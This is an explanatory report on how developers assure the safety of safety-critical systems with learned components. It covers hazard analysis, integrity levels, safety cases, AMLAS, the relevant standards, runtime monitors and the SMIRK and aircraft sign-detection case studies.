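# How developers assure the safety of new AI-driven safety-critical systems

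## What does it mean to assure the safety of a new AI-driven system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or wrong behaviour can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, train protection systems, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that such a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers do most of this work, and assessors, regulators and customers then examine it, ideally before the system enters service.

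Some industries have become very good at assuring safety. In 2022, commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report from the US National Academies. The methods behind that record were developed for machinery and hand-written software. Developers of cars, aircraft, trains, medical devices and robots now also want to use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. A learned component might pick out pedestrians in a camera image or flag a tumour on a scan.

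### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, a factory press that can close while the operator's hands are under the plunger presents a hazard even if it never injures anyone. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can both count as serious risks.

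No system has zero risk, so "safe" needs a threshold. The National Academies committee calls the level of risk that society accepts in a given context tolerable risk, and considers a system safe when its risk is below that level. The threshold varies with use and over time. The same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military use, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept now. Similarly, *System Safety* (Fairley, Pyster and Squires) cites a US military definition in which engineers seek acceptable risk within the constraints of cost, time and operational effectiveness. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires projects to show that every identified risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Developers are therefore expected to reduce a risk that is already tolerable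 if they can do so at little expense.

### From hazard analysis to monitoring

The conventional safety life cycle starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list the hazardous states a system can get into and trace what could cause each one. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the example of a fictional factory press with three operating hazards: the plunger traps the operator's hands, the drive machinery traps the hands, or the drive machinery traps the upper body. In the next step, risk assessment, engineers estimate each hazard's likelihood and severity and use the results to decide which safeguards matter most.

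Developers next write the safety requirements, each of which must state what has to happen and how dependably. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the example of a pressure vessel (IEC, 2022). To prevent a rupture, a valve must open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and the valve function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers get the first part of this requirement from the hazard analysis and the second from the risk assessment.

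The IEC reproduces figures from a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. It traced 44% of the failures to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning, so about two thirds of the faults were present before the systems entered service. With only 34 incidents, the exact percentages mean little (44% is 15 cases), but the large share traced to the specification explains why safety engineers spend so long specifying a system before they build anything.

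During design, engineers decide how to meet the requirements. They put a safety cage around the press's motor, clutch and drive belts, and make the press halt if someone tampers with the cage. They might give a vehicle radar and lidar as well as cameras, so that it can still sense the road if fog obscures one sensor.

Verification and validation come after that, and people outside the field often confuse them. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it is fit for its purpose. A valve that opens in 1.8 seconds at 2.6 bar passes verification, but the system fails validation if the vessel can burst at 2.4 bar. Engineers usually draw the process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left arm, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation going up the right arm. Each test on the right checks a requirement at the same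 height on the left.

Independent assessment guards against developers judging their own work. The National Academies committee wants the verification and validation team to be separate from the people who write the requirements and build the system. The UK Ministry of Defence asks projects to plan, where necessary, for review by qualified outsiders and submission to a safety regulator.

Safety assurance continues after release. In the British incident study, 20% of failures came from changes after commissioning and 15% from operation and maintenance. Operators therefore monitor the system for anomalies and wear. In British defence projects, in-service reports include the rate of safety-relevant events and any remedial action.

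### Integrity levels

Some functions deserve much more effort than others. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with SIL 1 the least demanding and SIL 4 the most. Each level corresponds to a band of risk reduction. In IEC's example, an accident that kills one person would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80, which falls in SIL 1, stretches the interval to about 800 years. The accident is as bad as it was before and only becomes rarer. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

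| Level | Risk reduction factor | A once-in-10-years accident becomes once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | over 10, up to 100 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | over 100, up to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

A higher SIL also typically requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation. As examples of the levels, the National Academies committee puts traffic lights at SIL 1 and an aircraft's computerised flight controls at SIL 4.

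Hardware fails at random as parts degrade, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software failures are systematic because software does not wear out. They come from mistakes such as a wrong specification, a missing function or a coding error, and every copy of the program contains the same fault. Since engineers cannot look up a failure rate for mistakes they have not found, standards bodies require stricter development methods, which they expect to leave fewer mistakes. According to IEC, integrity levels exist because systematic failures are important.

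Civil aviation sets a maximum accident rate for all of an aircraft's systems together and divides it among the failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the general objective as less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, each may occur at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers mostly support such figures by analysing how component failures combine.

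### Following a standard or arguing from goals

Under a prescriptive standard, a developer carries out a list of activities and an assessor checks that they were done. The people who wrote the standard are responsible for the reasoning that connects those activities to safety. Under a goal-based standard, the regulator sets the objective and the developer has to supply the reasoning. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes one change from the prescriptive approach to the goal-based one. In January 2005 the UK Ministry of Defence reissued its Defence Standard 00-56, stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers for explicit arguments supported by compelling evidence.

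Many regimes mix prescriptive rules with arguments from goals. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes acceptable means of complying with its rule on aircraft equipment and systems, but says it will consider others that a manufacturer proposes. Compliance with prescriptive rules is easier to check, and developers know in advance what it will cost them. These rules work best when the new system resembles the ones they were written for. Arguing from goals suits unfamiliar designs better, but it depends more on the developer's reasoning and the assessor's ability to find flaws in it.

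The usual vehicle for such an argument is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote out a small one for a control system with three hazards. In outline it runs as follows, with an assumption added from the SCSC's standard:

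- Top claim: the control system is acceptably safe.
  - Sub-claim: the developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard.
    - Evidence on hazard 1: a formal verification, that is, a mathematical proof that it cannot occur.
    - Evidence on hazard 2, which is catastrophic: a fault tree analysis that puts its probability below one in a million per year, the limit for catastrophic hazards.
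    - Evidence on hazard 3, which is major: a fault tree analysis that puts its probability below one in a thousand per year, the limit for major hazards.
    - Assumption: the engineers have identified all credible hazards.
  - Sub-claim: the developers built the software to the integrity levels that the hazards call for.
    - Evidence: process records for the primary protection system at level 4 and for the secondary one at level 2.

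A fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of component failures that could produce it, and engineers then combine the probabilities of those failures. All the work on the three hazards depends on the assumption that there are no others. If the engineers overlooked a fourth, the top claim could be false even if every item of evidence were flawless. The SCSC suggests that a reader could also reasonably ask why level 4 suits the primary protection system and level 2 the secondary one, and the developer might then have to justify the allocation. Holloway points out that safety arguments, unlike proofs in geometry, are rarely if ever deductive and establish a conclusion only to some level of confidence.

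Developers usually draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Claims go in rectangles, references to evidence in circles, the reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims in parallelograms, and assumptions in ovals marked with an A. Arrows run from the top claim down to the evidence. The SCSC stresses that the diagram proves nothing by itself. But it lets readers see where to object, and it can show developers gaps in their own argument. If the evidence for a low-level claim is missing, the SCSC advises developers to look for more and, if they can't find it, to weaken that claim and the claims above it that depend on it. Whether all this makes systems safer is disputed.

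### What a new system lacks

Conventional assurance relies a good deal on past evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence lets a project use existing data, for example from a civil certification authority, and do fewer new analyses and trials if the data meet well-known standards. Experience from earlier use can also count if the contractor shows that it applies to the updated system. For equipment already in service without a safety case, engineers may use accident and defect records and even anecdotes, and the ministry expects that people will already have found most, and very likely all, of the hazards.

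A new system has no operating record of this kind. Its developers must predict hazards that nobody has met yet, which makes it much harder to defend the assumption in the small safety case above that the engineers have found all the credible hazards. The threshold may also be unsettled, because ideas of tolerable risk typically shift while a new technology develops.

Often there is also no settled standard. The international standards committee for AI has acknowledged that many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and the National Academies committee says that some forbid certain applications of it. Standards bodies have begun to write AI-specific guidance, but it is arriving late. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that in aviation, the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE still listed their joint machine-learning standard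 as a draft on 2 October 2026 and planned to publish it on 31 December.

An assessor who has reviewed twenty railway signalling systems knows which hazards developers tend to forget and can compare a new hazard list with the previous twenty. No assessor has that experience with the first system of its kind. The National Academies committee also found minimal contact between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, whose methods, standards and cultures differ. People who can judge both a learned component and a safety argument well are presumably scarce.

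A system's novelty wears off as operating hours accumulate and assessors gain practice. Learning from data creates a different problem, which affects even a long-established product as soon as its developer replaces a hand-written component with a learned one.

### What a learned component breaks

Neural networks are the most common kind of learned component. To train one, developers give it many examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, to reduce a measure of error on those examples. The error rarely reaches zero, and even zero error would guarantee nothing about new examples, because existing statistical guarantees rest on assumptions that real use violates. Building a component this way undermines four premises of the life cycle described above.

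One assumption is that a complete specification exists. An engineer can write down when a valve must open, but nobody knows how to write down what arrangement of pixels amounts to a car. In practice the training examples serve as the specification, and the National Academies committee concludes that it will always be incomplete, since developers cannot collect data for every possible combination of inputs. They have to trust that the component will behave sensibly on cases that fall between the examples. Incomplete specifications are an old problem, as the British incident study shows, but it is much easier for a reviewer to notice what is missing from a written specification than from a million images.

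Conventional assurance also assumes that someone can review the code. Developers trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, run automated analysis on the program, and have experienced people read it. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and inspecting them does not reveal gaps or errors. The faults can be odd, as with an image classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for some narrow classes of disturbance, but the methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing for verification.

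Testing, in turn, needs a meaningful measure of coverage. For ordinary software, testers can count the share of statements or branches that their tests exercise. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a few images may exercise all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it handles other images. Coverage of the inputs would be more useful, but it is hard to define. Camera images have so many dimensions that, compared pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other. Many projects also train on data gathered for another purpose, with no clear limits on what it includes. A correct answer on one image also doesn't guarantee correct answers on similar images. Researchers made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, label a school bus as an ostrich by adding a disturbance too small for people to see.

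The last premise is that operating conditions stay as the developers expected. Every safety argument applies to an operating domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and users the developers designed the system for. A learned component is sensitive to differences an engineer might not think to mention. Its error rate can rise because the training data came from a simulator or included too few examples from part of the domain. It can also rise because rare cases become common, for example when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. New kinds of vehicle also appear on public roads, and new diseases in clinics, within the domain the system was designed for.

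One answer is to have the system recognise unfamiliar conditions and stop. A driving system for motorways in daylight and good weather could use satellite positioning to check that it is on a motorway and a camera to check for fog. If a learned component does the checking, though, that component makes errors too. Engineers can test a novelty detector, a mechanism that flags unfamiliar inputs, only on novelties they have thought of. The National Academies committee points out that engineers cannot establish before deployment whether those novelties resemble the ones the system will encounter.

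The committee also compares error rates. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a 5% error rate is considered excellent, while safety engineers design critical subsystems for failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose because a mistake about one image is not the same as a dangerous failure, and a car's camera takes many images of the same pedestrian. But the extra images help less than they would if errors were independent. A network that fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume in one frame will probably fail in the next for the same reason, so engineers cannot simply multiply the error probabilities for each frame.

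Suppose the developer of the factory press replaces the safety cage with a camera and a learned hand detector that stops the plunger when it detects a hand. The fault tree must now include the probability that the detector misses a hand, which depends on lighting, gloves, skin tone and anything else that varied too little in the training images. The process records for the required integrity level would normally report code reviews and coverage figures, but these are weak evidence that the detector works. The list of credible hazards must include the detector missing a hand for reasons no one on the team can predict. The developer needs either a different kind of evidence for both sub-claims or a press that stays safe when the detector is wrong.

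## What do developers do differently when a component is learned from data?

Developers can tell little from the code about how a learned component will behave, so they justify their choice of requirements, training data and tests, and add simpler equipment that keeps the system safe when the component is wrong. Safety researchers at the University of York developed a method for justifying these choices, called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Developers go through the stages while they build the component, and return to an earlier stage when they discover a problem at a later one.

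Each stage produces part of a safety case. The York group provides argument templates in Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for the component, its requirements and the supporting documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a paper on an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians, lists 34 items of evidence.

AMLAS mainly suits components that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze before release. It also takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, and its first template lists their correctness as an assumption. If the hazard analysis missed something, developers who follow AMLAS will not necessarily find it.

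### From a hazard to a requirement

Developers start by describing the operating domain in enough detail to test against. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. It lists four levels of rain and four of fog, the angle of glare, the ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly the sign is damaged. In a hospital, the operating domain includes how the hospital works. For example, models that predict deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which change with the demand for beds. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a description of the operating domain is complete.

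Next, the developers derive numerical requirements from the hazard, which in the example is a car entering a junction without stopping. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs in 1,000 miles to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the developers use the frame rate and the rule by which the car combines detections to work out how many frames the detector must get right. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far from the sign the detector must achieve this.

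Paterson and colleagues end up with three requirements:

- The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car does not obey a sign meant for another road.

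They don't show the arithmetic behind these figures, which make sense only when considered with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false detection rate would produce an imaginary stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software would have to ignore signs that appear in only a frame or two. If testers pooled the frames from all signs, a detector could meet the 95% figure while missing one sign in twenty completely.

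The requirements so far would apply equally to hand-written software. Developers now translate them into measures that machine-learning engineers use. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs. The performance requirement is a score of at least 0.90. The robustness requirement is that the detector keeps that score across all the listed levels of conditions such as rain and fog.

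This translation is probably the weakest step in the method. A single average can hide the errors that matter most. Hawkins and colleagues point out, for example, that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. Developers therefore have to show that a detector scoring 0.90 would also meet the three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions.

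### Choosing data and hiding some of it

Developers also write requirements for the training examples, because the examples act as a specification. AMLAS groups these requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

Relevant data resemble the inputs the component will receive in use. In the stop-sign example the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. Accuracy is mostly about whether the labels are correct. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. Balance is about the number of examples of each kind. DeepMind trained a model for acute kidney failure on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men, though doctors would use it for women too.

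Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and one picture of each would prove little. For most practical systems, developers have to list the gaps in their data and explain why those gaps are harmless. They can fill some gaps with synthetic images, as the stop-sign team does for heavy rain, but then they must show that these images are realistic enough.

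The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare the candidates on the internal test data. A separate group holds the verification data and uses them only after the developers consider a model ready for release. The developers must not see the verification data, because if they knew which pictures the model failed on, they could adjust it until it passed on those pictures without fixing the general weakness. AMLAS requires more separation between developers and verifiers for more critical components, up to verifiers from a different organisation.

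Verifiers try to make the model fail by testing it on realistic but difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. They include far more of these cases than a car would normally meet. This is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate on such a set doesn't measure how often the model would fail on the road. To estimate that, verifiers also need a representative sample, or must weight each difficult case by how often it occurs.

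Training needs relatively little extra work. Developers log their decisions, including the type of model, the settings and any earlier model they started from. They usually train many candidates. When several meet the safety requirements, developers have to choose between one that misses fewer signs and one that raises fewer false alarms. When a candidate fails, they may collect more images of the kind it got wrong and train again, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

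Verification can also show where a model stops working. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, testers add increasing amounts of artificial fog until the model's score drops below 0.90, which happens at half the maximum fog level on their scale. If fog in the operating domain never gets that thick, the result supports the robustness claim. Mathematical proofs are harder to use this way. Hawkins and colleagues note that users learn little about how a network will cope with rain from a proof that small changes in pixel values don't change its answer for one image.

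### Integration and monitoring

A model that passed its verification tests on the developers' computers may perform worse in the car. The car's smaller computer may need a compressed version of the network, with its parameters stored less precisely. The team therefore repeats those tests on the hardware the car will use.

The team then tests the whole system in scenarios such as changing lanes or negotiating a roundabout. Simulation allows many tests, but simulators often poorly represent sensor noise, including the reflections that confuse lidar. Engineers also connect real hardware to simulated surroundings, drive on test tracks, or run the new system in the background while an established one stays in control. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a hospital could try an eye-disease system for six months while clinicians still make every diagnosis.

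During development, the team also records its assumptions about hardware, sensors and surroundings. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two ways to check these assumptions after release. Online monitoring checks them while the system runs. For example, a car could measure the light level and return control to the driver when it gets too dark for the detector. In offline monitoring, people review whether the requirements still fit, as one team did when clinical use of a prostate cancer tool revealed hazards missing from the original analysis.

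AMLAS helps developers organise their evidence and lets reviewers see what is missing, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues say that their stop-sign example is illustrative and that they are still evaluating the method through case studies. They leave open how to choose metrics, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a product's life.

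### What the technical standards add

Carmakers can combine a method like AMLAS with several standards. The easiest way to see how the standards differ is to consider why a car might fail to brake for a pedestrian.

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers malfunctions such as a broken camera cable or a bug in the braking software. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how easily a driver could still prevent the harm. Its software methods rely on the code being written from a specification. Salay and colleagues reviewed the standard and recommended that it explicitly address the machine-learning life cycle, according to Paterson and colleagues.

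A system can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed, but the low sun behind a pedestrian may be too bright for it. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, along with foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to drive itself. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the function or restrict its use. They test the dangerous scenarios they know about, and drive or simulate widely to look for others. This approach suits learned components well because most of their errors are not malfunctions in the ordinary sense.

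The training data may have contained too few people in wheelchairs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety risks from the resulting shortcomings in an AI component's output, as well as from systematic errors and random hardware faults. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety argument. It focuses on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and its publication doesn't show how far firms follow it. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

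UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and its interactions with people who never chose to use it. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but does not set a pass mark for driving performance. It also requires developers to define indicators that would show, once the product is in service, that a claim in the safety case has become false. This makes it the closest of the four to the goal-based approach.

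Aviation is further behind. SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee on machine learning in 2019. According to committee slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of their standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. It will also go no higher than development assurance level C, on a scale where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, so in practice it excludes functions whose failure would be likely to kill people. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 brought in about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication has since slipped from June 2026 to the end of December. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, also lists an analysis of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards), due in mid-2027. The European regulator EASA has proposed general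 AI rules, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

For other industries, ISO/IEC has published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. ISO/IEC is following it with a specification, TS 22440, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Voting on a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

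### Simpler protection around the component

Even developers who do all of this can rarely claim the very low failure rates that safety engineers expect of critical equipment. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) suggests that combining extensions to conventional assurance may partly close this gap. The main design response is to make the system depend less on the learned component.

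This works because the protection can do a simpler task than the component it guards. A learned detector has to tell a person from a coat stand, while a laser scanner only has to measure the distance to whatever is in the way. The machine can stop for both, though some of those stops will be unnecessary.

The safety consultancy Adelard examined such designs for the UK's nuclear regulator in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). In the simplest design, every possible output of the AI is safe. For example, an AI system might adjust a flow rate while a mechanical stop prevents the valve from opening too far. Engineers can then ignore how the AI reaches its answers if they can show that every setting within the limits is safe, alone and in combination with other settings. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same stop would be just as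 safe, so the developer must also show that the AI is worth having.

Most useful systems can do harm within their normal range, so engineers add runtime monitors to them. These are separate mechanisms that check a component during operation and trigger a safe response when the component crosses a limit. Adelard describes three kinds, which differ in what they monitor.

An environment monitor checks whether the system is still inside its operating domain. Simple sensors can check location or light level. Novelty detectors for images usually have to learn from the same data as the component they guard, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors at present.

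A health monitor tracks the component's internal state, often through a confidence score. An image classifier may report 99% confidence, but Adelard warns engineers not to treat that figure as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. The score usually comes from the same network that classifies the image, and that network can give a wrong answer a high score.

A behaviour monitor checks the component's outputs and might, for example, reject a steering command that would overturn a vehicle at its current speed. Engineers often call a monitor that confines a component to fixed limits a safety cage, after the metal cage around dangerous machinery. A safety cage can block commands that are dangerous in themselves, but not a normally safe command that is wrong in the current situation, such as "continue straight ahead" when the detector has missed a pedestrian. Designers add redundant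 sensors because catching that error requires a second source of information about the pedestrian.

Developers can also restrict the operating domain so that difficult cases do not arise. They can keep a vehicle inside a fenced site, lower its speed, or install more lamps instead of trying to prove that the detector works in the dark. These measures all make the system less useful, and tighter limits leave less reason to use it.

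Monitors also need something safe to switch to. A warehouse robot can usually just stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't stop safely, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. If a conventional backup could do the whole job, the AI would normally be unnecessary, so the fallback is often a person. The car that hands over control in poor light is safe only if its driver is paying attention and has enough time to take over.

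### Splitting the risk: a warehouse robot

Redundancy eases the demands on a learned component, but it is easy to miscalculate by how much. Suppose a robot carries pallets around a warehouse where people work. It has a camera with a learned person detector and a separate laser scanner, and either can stop it. A dangerous miss occurs when neither stops the robot for a person in its path. The developer's target is at most one dangerous miss per million hours.

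The robot encounters people ten times an hour, or 10 million times in a million hours, so it may miss at most one person in 10 million. If the robot had only the camera, the detector would have to meet that limit alone, and testers would need tens of millions of encounters to confirm it.

Suppose the scanner fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters. In 10 million encounters it fails 1,000 times. The camera may then miss the person in only one of those 1,000 cases, so if the two devices fail independently, the camera needs a miss rate of 1 in 1,000:

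1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

A team could check a rate of 1 in 1,000 with several thousand staged encounters. In the first stage of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues allow redundancy from a conventional device to lower the requirement on the learned component.

But the multiplication is valid only if the camera is no more likely to miss someone when the scanner has failed than at other times. Suppose that 1% of scanner failures have a cause that also blinds the camera, such as a cloud of dust. Then 10 of the 1,000 failures lead to dangerous misses for this reason alone, which is ten times the budget. The camera also misses about one person in the other 990 cases, which brings the total to about 11.

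| Share of scanner failures that also blind the camera | Camera's miss rate otherwise | Dangerous misses per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1% | Zero | 10 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |

The third row shows that a better detector would hardly help. Even if the camera never missed anyone in clear air, the robot would still have ten times as many dangerous misses as the target allows.

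Testing each sensor separately would probably not reveal the problem. Over 10 million encounters, the camera misses about 10,000 people, only 10 of them because of the shared cause. Both devices would appear to meet their requirements. Engineers have to look for shared causes by asking what could affect both sensors and testing them together in those conditions. Besides dust, they would consider a common power supply, a knock that moves both sensors out of alignment, and a tall rack that hides a worker from both until the last moment.

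If dust is the only shared cause, the developer could add a dust sensor that stops the robot. A sensor that works in 95% of these cases would reduce the ten shared misses to 0.5 per million hours. That leaves 0.5 for the independent failures, so the camera's own miss rate has to improve to 1 in 2,000, as in the last row. The dust sensor must keep working in thick dust, or it will have the same weakness as the other two devices.

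Ten encounters an hour is also an assumption. If the warehouse hires more staff and the robot meets people 30 times an hour, the rate of dangerous misses triples, although neither the robot nor its software has changed. The operator would notice only if someone were counting the encounters.

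## What do published accounts of real projects report?

Developers rarely publish a safety case for a learned component in enough detail for outsiders to check it. The fullest public example is SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering firms, released its code, data and safety case, and explain them in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe the paper is the first peer-reviewed account of AMLAS being applied in full by people who did not help develop it.

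### SMIRK: braking for simulated pedestrians

The team kept the operating domain very simple so that it could finish a whole safety case within a two-year project. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

SMIRK uses radar to detect objects ahead. If the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, a novelty detector compares the image with the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible (for example, that the pedestrian is on the ground). SMIRK brakes at full force only if the detection passes these checks.

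The hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian or brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver can do nothing about ghost braking, so the team added the novelty detector to prevent it.

The main requirement on SMIRK's learned component is to detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. The team took this figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach it. The figure is therefore not based on how many injuries would be acceptable.

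All the data are simulated. The simulator had eight human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The developers trained the network on only three figures, all adults in casual or business clothes. For verification, engineers from a partner firm that had not worked on the model used three others: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. They tested it on 208,884 images.

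| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

Without the novelty detector, SMIRK fails the third requirement. With it, SMIRK passes all three, but misses almost 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. The extra misses occur because the novelty detector rejects some images in which the network has correctly found a pedestrian. In the team's breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the 2,762 images rejected in this way (92%) showed the construction worker, probably because his clothes differed from those of the three training figures. The novelty detector, a safeguard against ghost braking, had therefore made SMIRK worse at detecting road workers,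 although the overall figures still met their limits.

Another requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the team's results table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK with the novelty detector scored 2.3%, so it meets the table's limit but not the written requirement. Readers can find discrepancies like this only because the team published so much.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. In the other, braking cut the speed from 40 km/h to 11 km/h. Both count as passes, because SMIRK only has to start braking to pass the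 test. It never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in the remaining 13 scenarios.

The team had not solved one problem with the simulator by the end of the project. A simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, so the network saw almost no objects other than pedestrians. It learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the team added images of cylinders to the training data. The novelty detector also worked poorly on nearby objects, so the team switched it off for anything closer than 10 metres.

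Project members also found the test measures confusing. For example, a detection counts as false if the box SMIRK draws around a pedestrian overlaps too little with the correct box, even though SMIRK would be right to brake. The team spent considerable time agreeing on what the measures meant, and recommends that other project teams be trained in them.

The SMIRK safety case concludes that the learned component is safe within its operating domain. Others have since questioned how far that result extends. *PCICF* (2025) adds groups of up to three people to the SMIRK data, because scenes with a single pedestrian do not represent inner-city junctions. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), Siemens engineers Zeller and Schnitzer point out that even SMIRK's tiny operating domain led to a huge safety argument, and they consider it unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough.

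### From an aircraft safety target to an error rate

SMIRK's 93% did not come from a safety target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how developers could derive such a figure from one, using the example of an aircraft emergency braking system. Pai works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center.

The system looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they are approaching a restricted area. It can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilots look for the signs too, so an earlier safety assessment rated a failed warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows up to one minor failure per thousand flight hours. In the fault tree, the sign detector's share of this allowance is 4 misses in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each taxi operation is half that,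 or 2 in 10,000.

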